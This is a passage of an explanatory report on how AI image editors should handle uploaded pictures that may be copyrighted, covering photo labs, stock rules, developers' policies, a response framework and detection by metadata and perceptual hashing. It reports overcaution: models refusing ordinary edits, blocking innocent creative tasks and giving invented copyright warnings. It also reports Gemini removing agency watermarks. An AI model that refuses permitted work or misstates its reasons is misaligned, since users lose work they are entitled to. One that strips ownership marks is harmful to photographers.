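Labs have also made their most awkward mistakes with unmarked pictures. The Christian Science Monitor's *A photo too good to be yours?* (2005) described a new mother whose order of baby pictures was cancelled by the printing site Ofoto because it appeared to contain professional images. PetaPixel's *Walmart Requires a Written Release for Photos that Look “Too Professional”* (2011) describes a woman named Jessica who ordered prints for a friend's funeral. The friend and the friend's husband were both professional photographers, and the husband had emailed her the pictures. She ticked the permission box and paid, but Walmart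 would not hand over the prints without written releases. It also asked about scans of studio portraits from the 1970s that had no mark showing who took them.

Staff did not reliably stop even the clear cases. Professional Photographers of America, a trade association, had secret shoppers take clearly marked work to stores, and told The Christian Science Monitor that the stores refused to copy it only about three-quarters of the time. The association had already sued Kmart, which settled in 2000 for $100,000 and agreed to stricter rules.

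The system works best when the studio provides the release at the time of sale. Lifetouch's *Copy Authorization Form*, for customers of JCPenney's portrait studios, lets any photo lab, retoucher or digital artist reproduce and modify the pictures from a named session on the customer's behalf. It would also cover edits the customer makes with an image model. A model could read a scan of such a form, but it would have trouble confirming that the form was genuine or that the uploaded portrait came from that session.

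Photo labs also lose business when they ask for proof of copyright. In PetaPixel's *Walmart Telling Photo Lab Employees NOT to Ask for Proof of Copyright* (2020), an anonymous Walmart employee said that most customers abandoned their orders when a copyright message appeared on the kiosk screen. The employee said head office responded by telling staff not to ask at all. Walmart's published policy did not change, and the company did not answer PetaPixel's questions. If the account is right, many of the customers who left must have been printing their own photographs.

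A professional look is an even weaker clue for an editing service than it was for a clerk in 2005, because phones and image models now produce polished pictures. Clear marks are still a sensible reason to look more closely. A lab customer can wait a day for a studio to send a form, but someone trying out six backgrounds in ten minutes will probably use another service rather than wait.

### Stock agencies and their releases

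Stock agencies ask a lot of the photographers who supply them, because the advertisers and publishers who license the pictures need to know that nobody else will object to their use. Adobe's *Intellectual property guidelines*, updated in June 2026 for its agency Adobe Stock, require contributors to own or license the copyright in everything they submit. Some pictures also need a property release, which is signed permission from the owner of a building, artwork or other property shown.

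Adobe Stock does not accept pictures that show brand logos, cartoon characters, product packaging or copyrighted artwork, including graffiti. It also excludes trade dress, the distinctive look of a company or product, such as the brown of UPS delivery uniforms. Many of these pictures would be lawful in a newspaper or a family album, but Adobe Stock is stricter because it doesn't know where a buyer will use them. A picture of a mural that causes no legal problem in a travel article could lead to a claim if it appears in a car advertisement.

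Contributors can appeal if Adobe refuses or removes their pictures. If editors at Stocksy, a smaller agency, suspect that a photographer used AI on a file, they send it back and ask which tools the photographer used. Stocksy admits that both its reviewers and AI detectors can make mistakes, and that conventional retouching can leave traces similar to those left by AI. For a photographer with hundreds of pictures on sale, one wrong refusal is usually a small loss. The agency can be strict because it has plenty of other pictures to sell.

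An editing service would be nearly useless if it applied these standards to every upload. Almost any street photograph contains a shop sign or a branded jacket, and most people only want to send the result to friends. Stock rules are a better guide when users say they are preparing an advertisement, because the model could then offer to remove a logo or replace a mural.

The stock rules also show why a service should not treat every request to remove a logo as suspicious. Adobe tells contributors to remove recognisable logos before they submit a picture, so a photographer who asks a model to remove the maker's badge from a pair of shoes may be trying to avoid a trademark problem. This is quite different from removing an agency's watermark, because the badge identifies who made the shoes, not who took the photograph.

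### Notices and fingerprints on sharing platforms

Platforms such as YouTube mostly let people publish first and deal with complaints later. Under the US notice-and-takedown rules, a rights holder who finds a copy can ask the platform to remove it. A platform that meets the law's conditions and acts promptly avoids paying damages for what its users stored there. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the platform restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the rights holder sues.

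YouTube also uses an automatic system called Content ID. Rights holders with large catalogues supply reference copies of their recordings and films, and YouTube compares each new upload with digital fingerprints made from them. When it finds a match, the rights holder can block the video, collect its advertising income or track its audience. Rights holders choose the income in more than 90% of cases, so the video usually stays up.

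An uploader who disputes a Content ID claim may wait up to 30 days for an answer, and the claimant makes the first decision. YouTube's transparency report for the first half of 2021 counted about 722 million claims. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them but won about 60% of those disputes, so more than 2 million claims failed. The true number of mistaken claims may be higher, since some uploaders probably don't dispute them.

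In the EU, Article 17 of the 2019 copyright directive goes further than American law. It requires large sharing platforms to make their best efforts to keep out works that rights holders have identified to them. Platforms must also let users quote, parody and make pastiches, and have a person review disputed removals. The article covers services that give the public access to uploaded works, so it probably doesn't apply to an editing service that returns a picture only to the person who asked for it.

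Content ID depends on public posting and on advertising income to share with rights holders, and private editing provides neither. Most edited pictures go back to one user without appearing in public, so the photographer never sees them and can't send a notice. Few individual photographers would have been able to join Content ID, which covers video and sound, though Meta runs a similar tool for still images.

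An editing service could check uploads against a library of references supplied by rights holders before generating an image. A match would not show whether the user has permission. YouTube can leave a video online while the uploader and the rights holder argue about it. For an editing service, the nearest equivalent is to tell the user about the match and ask whether she has permission.

Takedown notices would help most where the service also hosts a public gallery, because a rights holder can see the edited picture there and ask for its removal. The service can then refuse further edits of the same upload.

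### What Adobe asks of people who upload pictures

Adobe now sells generative editing alongside its conventional tools, mainly through a family of models called Firefly. Its user guidelines for generative features, updated on 15 May 2026, prohibit uploads that violate someone else's copyright or trademark, which "may include" an input or reference image containing a third party's copyrighted content. This wording leaves room for lawful uses, such as editing a client's licensed photograph, which also contains a third party's content, but it gives users little help in telling which uploads would break the rule.

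Adobe may review prompts, uploads and results, automatically or by hand, and can disable the accounts of people who break the rules. Rights holders can report misuse through a form. Adobe's 2026 terms for business customers make the customer "solely responsible" for most input and give the customer ownership of the output, but let Adobe block either if it decides that a third party's rights are at stake. These terms divide responsibility between Adobe and its customers, but would not by themselves protect Adobe from a claim by a photographer who has not agreed to them.

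Adobe's software also lets users open other people's pictures in its editors. In *Copyright infringement* (2025), a thread on Adobe's support forum, a photographer complained that the Acrobat browser extension put an edit button on pictures across the web, including those of the stock agency Getty Images. Clicking the button opened the picture in Adobe Express, a simple online editor, with no warning that the picture might be protected. She also said the tool removed watermarks from her pictures.

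An Adobe employee checked Getty's pictures and found clear ownership and licensing information in their metadata. The employee agreed that the tool should read this information and warn users or, where relevant, stop the edit, and promised to raise this with the engineers. The thread doesn't include the engineers' decision. A warning would be easy to add for pictures like Getty's because the information is already in the file.

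The employee also wrote that a visible watermark shows other people who owns a picture but "is not something that our software can use". That may have been true of Adobe's tool in 2025, but it isn't true of all image models. ChatGPT evidently detected the watermark on the TechRadar reviewer's photograph, since it declined to remove it.

### Whether a generative editor is only a better Photoshop

Several forum members defended Adobe in that thread. One, a graphic designer who teaches, pointed out that people have always been able to retouch anyone's picture in Photoshop. Another wrote that Adobe can't police copyright or control what people do with software on their own computers. On this view, a generative editor is a faster version of the same tool, and the user should bear the same responsibility.

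For many edits, an image model is comparable to a photo editor. If a user brightens a portrait or crops it to a square, the result is much the same whether she uses the editor's tools or types an instruction to the model. Either way, she chooses the picture and the change, and decides whether to publish the edited picture.

The point about control is weaker. Adobe has blocked images of banknotes on its customers' own computers for more than 20 years, so it can restrict what they do there when it can reliably recognise the picture. ChatGPT and Gemini run on their companies' machines, and OpenAI already inspects uploads for other reasons. They resemble Linn Photo more than Photoshop in that the customer brings a picture and the company's equipment makes the copy. A model downloaded and run at home is closer to conventional software.

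The main reply to the Photoshop comparison is that a generative editor supplies creative work as well as tools. Stocksy draws roughly this line. It lets photographers use the clone tool, the healing brush and Photoshop's Content-Aware Fill, as long as the fill samples from the photographer's own image. It bans Generative Fill, which creates new pixels, even for removing a logo. Stocksy's reasons are that the US Copyright Office does not currently recognise purely generative artwork as protectable, and that clients may object if software labels a picture as made with AI. These reasons have little to do with infringement, but the rule shows that people in the trade see a practical difference between the two kinds of editing.

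How much that difference matters depends on the request. Suppose a user uploads an illustrator's drawing of a fox and types "now draw it asleep". In Photoshop, the user would have to draw the sleeping fox or pay someone who could. The model draws it, keeping the character's face and the illustrator's way of shading fur, and so does work that the user might have bought from the illustrator. If the user asks the model only to put the original drawing on a blue background, the model adds almost nothing that takes an illustrator's skill, although the result still copies the fox.

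A service could reasonably leave the second kind of request largely to the user, as Photoshop does, and examine the first more closely. Watermark removal doesn't fit this division, because the model creates only a small patch of background, but the edit may harm the photographer more than a new drawing would. The photo lab's experience with marked portraits is a better guide for this case, because a company that ignores a notice in plain view will struggle to claim that it didn't know.

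## Choosing between editing, limiting, asking and refusing

Before choosing a response, a company has to decide how much responsibility to take for what its users do. Some people think only the user should be responsible for an edit, because the model is just a tool. Others think the company must keep protected work out of its service. A more moderate view is that the response should depend on the request.

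### The case for leaving responsibility with the user

Unlike the service, the user knows whether she took the photograph, bought a licence or copied it from a website, and she decides where the edited picture will appear. Most of the harm to a rights holder comes from publishing or selling the picture, which happens later and elsewhere. Members of Adobe's forum made essentially this argument when they compared generative editing with Photoshop.

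Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, made a related case against blanket refusals when the company launched image generation in ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), she wrote that employees of AI labs should not decide what people may create. She thought developers dwell on worst cases, undervalue small everyday benefits such as a good joke, and rarely count the good things that never happen because a model refused.

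OpenAI's launch tests offer some support for her view. When external testers tried to get round the rules, the system with filters alone avoided wrongly refusing 94.1% of the time. When the chat model could also refuse, that figure fell to 85.6%, while the share of cases without a violation rose only from 95.5% to 97.1%. On prompts that reflected real-world use, the extra refusals made almost no difference to either figure. OpenAI did not report results for copyright separately.

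Jang did not discuss copyright either. Her examples were public figures, offensive content, hate symbols and minors. Her argument applies only partly to copyright, because a photographer who loses a sale has a more definite complaint than someone who dislikes a meme. She also supported having rules, but wanted them to be more precise and to target real harm.

Leaving all responsibility with the user works badly when the rights holder can't find the user or never sees the edit. It also seems wrong when the user has said what she is doing. Few people would excuse a print-shop clerk who heard a customer say "I don't want to pay the photographer" and kept printing.

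### The case for keeping protected work out

The studios suing Midjourney want the company to stop producing their characters, and many artists want image services to go further. In March 2025, ChatGPT users uploaded family photographs and asked for versions in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. The artist Karla Ortiz, who is suing the companies behind other image generators, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI was exploiting the studio's name, work and reputation to promote its products. A lawyer in the same article accepted that copyright does not protect style, but thought that might not settle the matter, because anyone could freeze a frame of a Ghibli film and find substantially similar elements in the AI pictures.

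Ortiz's complaint is mainly about who profits. The company earns money or attention from an edit whose appeal comes partly from someone else's work. It can also inspect every request, which an illustrator can't do, so if the company does nothing, she has to search the web for copies after they have spread.

Some companies have adopted such exclusion rules. Adobe Stock accepts AI-generated pictures, but Adobe's *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bars contributors from using prompts that name artists, fictional characters or creative works, or that ask for something "in the style of" another work. A rule about prompt wording is easy to explain and check, but it doesn't cover an uploaded drawing.

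Broad exclusions also block people who have every right to do the work. Leong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* that Anthropic had restricted its programming assistant, Claude Code, to stop people cloning or recreating existing video games, and that legitimate developers were furious. Participants in a University of Chicago study of generative AI users said that the filters stop obviously malicious content well but often block innocent creative tasks. One participant was so "afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings" that they stopped using the tool.

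A company also can't exclude what it doesn't recognise, so an unknown photographer's unmarked work would still get through.

### The case for judging each request

A user can upload the same film poster to make a parody or a pirated T-shirt. If the service judges only the upload, it will treat both requests alike and get one of them wrong. Judging the whole request lets it use whatever evidence there is, including the instruction and the rest of the conversation.

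The main objection is that judgment can be erratic. When The Decoder asked ChatGPT for Ghibli-style pictures in 2025, some attempts succeeded and others produced copyright warnings. The outlet suspected that the language model had generated the warnings without any such restriction from OpenAI. Participants in the Chicago study also saw identical requests produce different results. A second objection is that users who learn what to say will get more than users who don't.

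Both problems are real, but a company can reduce the first with written rules and worked examples, while both other approaches get whole classes of requests wrong. So judging each request seems best. It will often give the same result as treating the model as a tool, because most requests are unclear and little is at stake, but it leads to a refusal when a user asks to remove a stock agency's watermark.

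### What the developers have published

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to respect artists and other creators, and their rights in their work, while still trying to help the user. This rule has "root" authority, the highest level in the document, so neither users nor developers who build products on the model can override it.

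OpenAI illustrates the rule with two examples, neither of which involves an uploaded image. In one, a user asks for a song's lyrics, and the model declines to give the full text but offers to analyse the song's themes. In the other, a user asks for a paywalled news article, and the model declines to bypass the paywall but offers to help find information about the period. Both users want a work they don't have, whereas a user who uploads a picture already has the work.

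Another rule in the same document fits uploads better. Under this rule, the model should comply with limited requests to transform or analyse content that the user has directly provided, even if the output would normally count as restricted or sensitive. The rule on creators comes under the heading "Restricted content", so this exception appears to apply to it. OpenAI also tells the model to assume that the user has the rights and permissions to provide the content, which suggests that the exception extends to copyright.

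However, there are several reasons to doubt that the exception settles how a model should edit pictures:

- OpenAI does not mention copyright in the exception. The tasks it lists, such as translating, summarising and correcting grammar, all involve text.
- The model may use only material from the user's input, without adding new disallowed content. Brightening a portrait meets that condition, but drawing an illustrator's fox in a new pose may not.
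- The exception and the rule on creators both have root authority. When two root rules conflict, OpenAI tells the model to default to inaction, so a model that saw a conflict here would refuse.

OpenAI makes the exception because transforming content adds little risk if the user already has it, especially when other tools could do the same job. This makes sense for cropping a photograph, but much less for removing a watermark, because a user with a watermarked preview doesn't yet have the clean picture.

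Even if the exception applies, the user may get a refusal, since OpenAI reserves the right to use systems outside the model to block requests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product. OpenAI has updated the Spec at least twice since October 2025, in December 2025 and August 2026, but the summaries in its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the rule on creators.

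Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check how well its image models follow the rule. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released 596 test prompts covering every policy section of the Spec, but only for text conversations. OpenAI tests behaviour with images internally.

#### The refusal to imitate living artists

In 2025, OpenAI refused to imitate living artists but permitted "broader" studio styles, according to the company's explanation quoted in Axios' *ChatGPT's new image generator blurs copyright lines* (2025). That distinction is hard to apply to Studio Ghibli, whose style owes a great deal to its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who was alive at the time.

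In a forum thread, *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, a user complained about a blocked prompt that named the photographer Alex Webb. Another member suggested leaving out the name and describing the look instead, as golden-orange sunlight filtering through a dusty haze. This is a reasonable alternative edit, since nobody owns that kind of light, but it also shows that refusing the original prompt prevents little.

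The refusal may or may not still apply. In its September 2026 system card, OpenAI neither repeats it nor withdraws it.

#### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's constitution describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have. The January 2026 version lists a few things Claude must never do, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Copyright infringement is not on the list, and Anthropic leaves Claude to judge how to weigh creators' rights against things like creative expression and access to information.

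Anthropic's instructions for its own apps are more specific. The company publishes these system prompts, which a model receives before a conversation starts. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. He found new instructions about lyrics and discussed another part under the heading "Don't draw copyrighted characters or logos". If the instruction is as broad as Willison's heading, it would stop the model from drawing a studio's character for pirated mugs, but also from placing a client's logo on a designer's mock-up.

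Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy forbids users from violating other people's intellectual property rights. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. The policy covers what users may do with Google's tools, but not when Gemini should edit, ask or refuse.

### The Gemini watermark episode

In March 2025, Google gave developers wider access to experimental image editing in its Gemini 2.0 Flash model. People soon used it to remove watermarks, including those of Getty Images, from stock photographs and posted the results on social media. TechCrunch reported that the model also filled in the picture behind the watermark, though it struggled with some semi-transparent watermarks and those that covered much of the image. Google said that using its tools to infringe copyright violated its terms of service and that it was monitoring the experimental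 release.

TechCrunch reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined to remove watermarks. GPT-4o deserves a little less credit for refusing, because it could hardly have done the edit well at the time. OpenAI did not launch the model's own image generation until 25 March, after the report.

Google's response put the responsibility on the user, which is particularly hard to defend here. A service can spot this problem without a database of photographs, because the agency's name is written across the picture and the user is asking to remove it.

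ChatGPT still appears to decline such requests, but this is based on a single test in which the TechRadar reviewer uploaded a watermarked photograph. There is less public evidence about current Gemini models. Scenario's *Content Policy & Copyright* is a help page from a platform that offers several companies' image models. It calls Gemini the most restrictive of them and says it blocks many brands and characters even when the user wants only a stylistic reference. This does not show that Google has fixed the problem, because a model can be strict about famous characters and still remove an agency's watermark.

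### Four questions about a request

A service can get more consistent results by asking the same four questions about each request:

1. What would the edit do to the protected part? It might leave none of it in the result, adjust it slightly, or make something new from it. Removing an ownership mark needs separate attention, because it can hide who owns the work.
2. What does the evidence show about permission? The evidence includes marks on the picture, what the user has said, and any other files in the conversation. The service should generally believe the user unless something in plain view contradicts her, as the copyright notices did in the *Olan Mills* case. The absence of a mark proves nothing either way.
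3. What use is likely? A stated purpose is the best evidence. An instruction such as "transparent background, sized for a shirt printer" also helps. A famous subject or a professional look does not show that the user plans to sell anything.
4. If the service makes the wrong choice, can anyone undo the harm? A mock-up shown at one meeting does little lasting damage. A clean copy of a stock photograph can spread across many websites, and the agency will never get its watermark back onto all of them.

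The fourth question resembles guidance OpenAI gives its models for tasks with real-world side effects. Under that guidance, a model should minimise irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the goal and favour reversible approaches.

If nothing protected would remain in the result, the service should make the edit and can skip the other questions. It should refuse only if the edit would do something the law reserves for the rights holder and there is clear evidence that the user lacks permission or plans an unlawful use. In other cases, it should choose the mildest response that deals with the problem. How clear the evidence must be depends on how harmful wrong refusals are compared with wrong compliances.

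Asking the user a question makes sense only if a plausible answer would change the response. Otherwise the question wastes her time, and if the service would refuse whatever she said, it is also misleading.

### Paintings, old engravings and clients' logos

If a user uploads a photograph of a modern painting and asks for a description to read to a blind friend, the model should describe the painting. It produces no picture, and a description of the figures, colours and mood doesn't normally copy what copyright protects in a painting. OpenAI's lyrics example supports this, since the model there won't reproduce the song but offers to analyse it. If the user later pastes the description into an image model and asks for a replica, the service can check that request then.

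The next user uploads a scan of an engraving from the 1890s and asks for it in colour. The copyright has almost certainly expired, so the service should make the edit. If a picture library has put its watermark on the scan, removing the mark is probably lawful too, because the watermark rules target people who hide an infringement, and a faithful scan of an old print generally gains no new copyright in the United States or the EU. However, the user may have agreed to terms on the library's website that forbid removing it. The service still has to be fairly confident about the engraving's age. A dated caption helps, but without one, the user's word is enough if the picture looks that old.

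Suppose a graphic designer uploads a client's logo and a photograph of a blank coffee cup, and asks the model to put the logo on the cup. The edit reproduces the whole logo, and the designer offers no proof of permission. But people who make mock-ups usually work for the brand or hope to, and the result is a picture for a presentation. The service should make the edit without asking, and should take care not to redraw the logo. It should respond differently if the user wants the logo on packaging for goods the brand didn't make, because buyers could think the brand made them.

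This designer may well run into a block in practice. Scenario lists trademarked logos among the most common triggers and says that a reference image can cause a block even if the text prompt is harmless.

### Family portraits and stock watermarks

A man uploads a torn studio portrait of his grandparents from the 1970s, with the studio's stamp in the corner, and asks the model to repair it. He owns the print, but the studio or its successors may still own the copyright. The repair copies the whole photograph and adds very little to it. He probably wants it for the family, and the studio may have closed decades ago. If the studio objects, it can still ask him to stop or to pay for copies. The model should repair the portrait and keep the stamp, restoring it if the tear runs through it.

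If he also asks the model to remove the stamp, the service can decline that part and do the rest. The stamp may be the only record of who took the photograph, and he loses little by keeping it. Refusing the whole job would repeat the mistake Walmart made when it asked for releases for old unmarked portraits.

Rules about people could also block reasonable edits. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, updated in July 2025, barred users from editing pictures of any real person without "their explicit consent". Taken literally, this would forbid restoring a portrait of anyone who had died without giving consent. In *Your AI logic for user guidelines is highly flawed* (sswitze1, 2025), a customer complained that Adobe's Firefly refused to smooth wrinkled shirts in family portraits, while Google's Nano Banana made the same corrections. The customer mentioned no copyright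 warning, so the cause was probably a filter for another kind of harm.

The service should not remove a stock agency's watermark, because a paying customer can download a clean copy. If the user says she has a licence, the service doesn't need to decide whether she is telling the truth. It can ask her to upload the file that came with the licence. This takes an honest customer a minute, and the file will look better than anything the model could reconstruct. If she is only trying out a layout, which is largely what agencies supply previews for, the service can make her other changes and leave the watermark in place.

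A photographer who has lost the clean version of her own picture can't download another from an agency. A service could remove her watermark if the name on the picture matches the name on her account, or if she uploads other unmarked photographs from the same shoot. Neither check proves ownership, but a thief would find both harder to pass than ticking a box to claim it.

### Parody, merchandise and redrawn art

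Suppose a user uploads the poster for a disaster film and asks for a version in which the hero is fleeing a pile of unwashed dishes, with a joke title. People have to recognise the poster to get the joke, so removing every protected part would spoil it. The humour is clear from the request and will be clear in the result. The service should make the picture. It can leave out the studio's logo and the credits at the bottom so that nobody mistakes the parody for an official advertisement. American law is less favourable to a joke that has nothing to do with the film, but that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to refuse a picture that people make mostly to amuse their friends.

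Merchandise is usually a clearer case. A user uploads a screenshot of a studio's cartoon mouse and asks for a clean, print-ready version for shirts in her online shop. The model would reproduce the character, the purpose is commercial, and studios sell licences for this use. A licensed manufacturer would normally have artwork from the studio and wouldn't need a screenshot. The service should decline and offer to design a new character that differs from the mouse in more than minor details. If the user says she does have a licence, the service can ask for the studio's artwork, much as it would ask for a clean stock file.

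If the same user wanted a single shirt for her daughter's birthday, the fourth question would matter more. The edit would still copy the character and may be unlawful in some countries, but serious harm to the studio is hard to identify, so a service could reasonably make it. A service that blocks a studio's characters outright, as Google now does with many of Disney's, would refuse both this parent and the shopkeeper.

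The illustrator's drawing is the hardest of these cases. A user uploads an ink drawing of a fox, with a small signature, and asks for it as a watercolour. The new version would keep the pose, expression and character design. The model can't tell from the request whether the user is the illustrator, a publisher with permission, a student learning about watercolour or someone who wants the picture without paying for it.

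OpenAI's refusal to imitate living artists would miss this request, because the user wants the illustrator's drawing in a different style.

The service might ask what the watercolour is for, because the answer could change the response. If the user says she is practising, the service can make it. If it is for a book cover and she doesn't mention permission, the service can say that the illustrator would need to agree, and offer to paint a different fox in the meantime. If she says the illustrator has agreed, the service should accept that, since nothing in the picture contradicts her. In any of these cases, leaving out the signature hides who drew the fox, but copying it onto the watercolour implies that the illustrator painted that too. Unless the user is the illustrator, a caption such as "after a drawing by", followed by the illustrator's name, avoids both problems.

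### Wording the response

Each response has its own way of going wrong.

| Response | Example of suitable wording | Typical failure | What people can do about a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | "Here's the engraving in colour." | The model adds a lecture about copyright | A rights holder can report the picture |
| Edit with limits | "I've repaired the tear and left the studio's stamp in place." | The model holds something back without mentioning it | The user can supply a release or a clean file |
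| Alternative edit | "I can't put this character on shirts for sale, but I can design a new one for your shop." | The model silently ignores the upload and draws something else | The user can decline the offer or show a licence |
| Flag or ask | "What will you use the watercolour for?" | The question gives away which answer gets the edit | The user can add to her answer or correct it |
| Refuse | "I can't remove the agency's watermark. If you've bought the picture, upload the clean file and I'll make your other changes." | The user gets an unexplained error or a false reason | The user can ask for a review, if the company offers one |

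#### Lecturing

A user who wants her engraving coloured doesn't need a paragraph about respecting artists. OpenAI discourages such moralising in general. In one of its published examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer starts on the plan, while OpenAI marks the other as a violation because it begins by asking the user to address ethical concerns.

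Tone also matters when the service declines a request. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, quotes an instruction never to use bullet points when declining a task, because the extra care "helps soften the blow". A refusal of an edit needs only a sentence or two that name the part of the request that caused the problem and then say what the model can do. OpenAI moved in this direction in September 2025, when it changed the refusal style in the Model Spec to what it calls safe completion, where the model helps as far as its rules allow. An older model might have refused the whole request.

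#### Questions that invite lies

If the model asks users whether they have permission to use an image, anyone who wants the edit will soon learn to say yes. The Model Spec similarly tells the model not to tailor political persuasion to a user who gives his age and family details, because OpenAI expects that other people would pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

Asking whether the user has the right to copy a work may inform an honest user who didn't know that buying a print doesn't include that right. A service worried about dishonest users would do much better to request something a legitimate user would already have, such as the stock photo without its watermark. An open question about purpose falls between the two, because a determined liar can answer it but can't tell from the question which answer the service wants.

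When a program sends a request and nobody can answer a question, the service needs a default, such as leaving the ownership mark in place and making the rest of the edit.

#### Silence and false reasons

Silently ignoring an upload may confuse the user more than refusing the request. If she uploads the fox drawing and gets back a different fox, she may conclude that the model is bad at following instructions and keep trying. The service should tell her that it left out the drawing, and why.

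Unexplained errors cause similar trouble. Scenario's customers sometimes see only "An internal error occurred" and an error number. In an earlier version of the same help page, Scenario warned that a blocked request might fail silently and that the company couldn't see why a model's provider had rejected a particular prompt. Without an explanation, a user can't tell whether to remove a logo, change a word or give up.

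The reason a service gives may also be wrong. If The Decoder was right that the chat model improvised its copyright warnings, users were trying to comply with a rule that didn't exist. Axios noticed that most of its rejected requests failed only after ChatGPT had drawn most of the picture, which suggests that many checks come late. A better design would have the filter that blocked the picture pass its actual reason to the chat model, which could then explain it in plain language. OpenAI's Model Spec already requires something similar when local law forces a model to omit content that the Spec would allow. The model should then say what type of information it removed and why.

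#### Remedies

Rights holders can complain about edits they can see. OpenAI has a help page on how to report ChatGPT images that may violate its usage policies, and Adobe has a form for rights holders.

A user whose request is wrongly refused has fewer options. Usually she can only reword the request or try another service. Scenario automatically refunds failed generations, except on Grok models, but she still doesn't have her picture. A company could do better by letting her attach a release, a licence or a file from the same shoot and request a review. Few users would bother for a birthday card, but a restorer or designer who edits other people's pictures for a living might use this option every week.

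## Recognising that an uploaded image is probably someone else's

A service needs evidence to distinguish a portrait someone else made from the user's own snapshot before it can treat them differently. That evidence may be in the pixels, the file, an outside database or the conversation. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, looking for marks on the picture and data in the file before searching a registry or the web.

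### Watermarks, signatures and notices

A service can run a text-recognition program on an uploaded image and search the resulting text for the © symbol, phrases such as "all rights reserved" and the names of stock agencies. A separate program is useful even if the service already has a model that can read pictures, because such models often ignore copyright notices, as *Bridging the Copyright Gap* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found with pictures of text. A full notice also gives the year of first publication and the owner's name, and an early enough year suggests that the copyright has expired.

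Where text appears in an image matters as much as what it says. An agency's name repeated diagonally across the whole picture almost certainly marks an unpaid preview. If a woman in a photograph is holding a book with a © on its cover, the notice applies to the book, not the photograph.

A mark on a picture shows that somebody has claimed it, but that person may not own it. People who repost photographs often stamp their own account names on them. Some phones print the camera's model in the corner, which has nothing to do with ownership. The user's own signature looks like a stranger's until the service compares it with the name on the account.

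### Metadata and Content Credentials

Photographs can carry several kinds of metadata. The camera records Exif data, such as the date and exposure. IPTC data, which follows a news-industry standard, has fields for the creator, copyright notice and terms of use. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report for Microsoft by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), explains that anyone can change either kind because neither has a digital signature.

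Content Credentials, the signed records defined by the C2PA standard, are harder to forge because the signature lets software detect changes to the record. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds only two security claims in the C2PA specifications, neither of them about ownership: that software can detect tampering with the credentials, and that it can detect changes to certain parts of the file. Young and colleagues note that people can add credentials to an existing picture, and that the signer can say anything about its history. Someone could therefore sign a copied photograph, so a service has to decide how far to trust the signer.

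A service can infer very little from missing metadata. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes remove Content Credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The problem is old. IPTC's *Many social media sites still remove image rights information from photos* reported on a test in 2016. In a 2019 test described in IPTC's *What does Facebook do with your photo metadata*, Facebook kept a few rights fields in some formats and removed the rest. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded AI-generated pictures and videos to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that the platforms commonly strip signals that mark them as AI-made. Those signals don't identify an owner, but the same platforms probably strip ownership metadata at least as often.

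Treating missing credentials as suspicious would work only if nearly every picture had them. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) makes this point about detecting AI content. At present, such a rule would mostly flag people uploading family photographs they had received through a messaging app.

Metadata can also suggest that the image is the user's own. A file with full camera settings and a date from this morning probably came straight from a phone or camera, and the user may well have taken the picture. A creator field that matches the name on the account is also evidence, although anyone can type a name there.

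### Matching fingerprints, with a worked example

A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the picture itself, so it can still be used when the metadata is lost. The service calculates the upload's code and compares it with codes in a registry of known works, much as YouTube's Content ID does for video. The code is a perceptual hash, which is designed to change only slightly when the picture changes slightly. An ordinary checksum would not work because changing a single pixel changes it completely.

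*MONET* (2026), which used a common 64-bit hash to remove duplicates from a large collection of images, describes how to calculate it:

1. Convert the picture to greyscale and shrink it to 32 by 32 pixels.
2. Apply a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a mixture of broad and fine patterns of light and dark.
3. Keep the 64 numbers that describe the broadest patterns.
4. Write 1 for each number above the median and 0 for each of the others.

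The service compares two pictures by counting the positions at which their codes differ. If the first eight bits of a registered drawing's code are 10110010 and those of an upload's are 10100010, they differ in one place. Suppose that, over all 64 bits, a resaved copy of the drawing differs from the original in 3 places, a copy with a large caption in 8, and a tightly cropped copy in 27. A service that tolerates 4 differing bits will catch only the resaved copy, and one that tolerates 10 will also catch the captioned copy. Neither will catch the crop, and raising the tolerance to 27 would match many unrelated pictures, because two random codes differ in only 32 places on average.

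The tolerance also determines how often unrelated pictures match by chance. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) makes the usual simplifying assumption that the bits for unrelated pictures are independent and random. If each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, all 2⁶⁴ possible codes, about 18 billion billion, are equally likely. The number of codes that differ from a given code in at most *t* places is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(64, *i*) for *i* from 0 to *t*. For a tolerance of 10, that is about 184 billion codes, so an unrelated picture has about one chance in 100 million of matching. Multiplying that chance by the number of pictures in the registry gives the expected number of chance matches for each upload.

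| Differing bits allowed | Chance that an unrelated picture matches | Chance matches per upload, against a billion works |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 27 trillion | 1 in every 27,000 uploads |
| 7 | 1 in 26 billion | 1 in every 26 uploads |
| 10 | 1 in 100 million | About 10 for every upload |

With a billion registered works, a tolerance of 10 would match every holiday snapshot by chance to about ten strangers' pictures. A tolerance of 4 makes chance matches negligible for any one user but misses more altered copies.

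#### Why real pictures do worse

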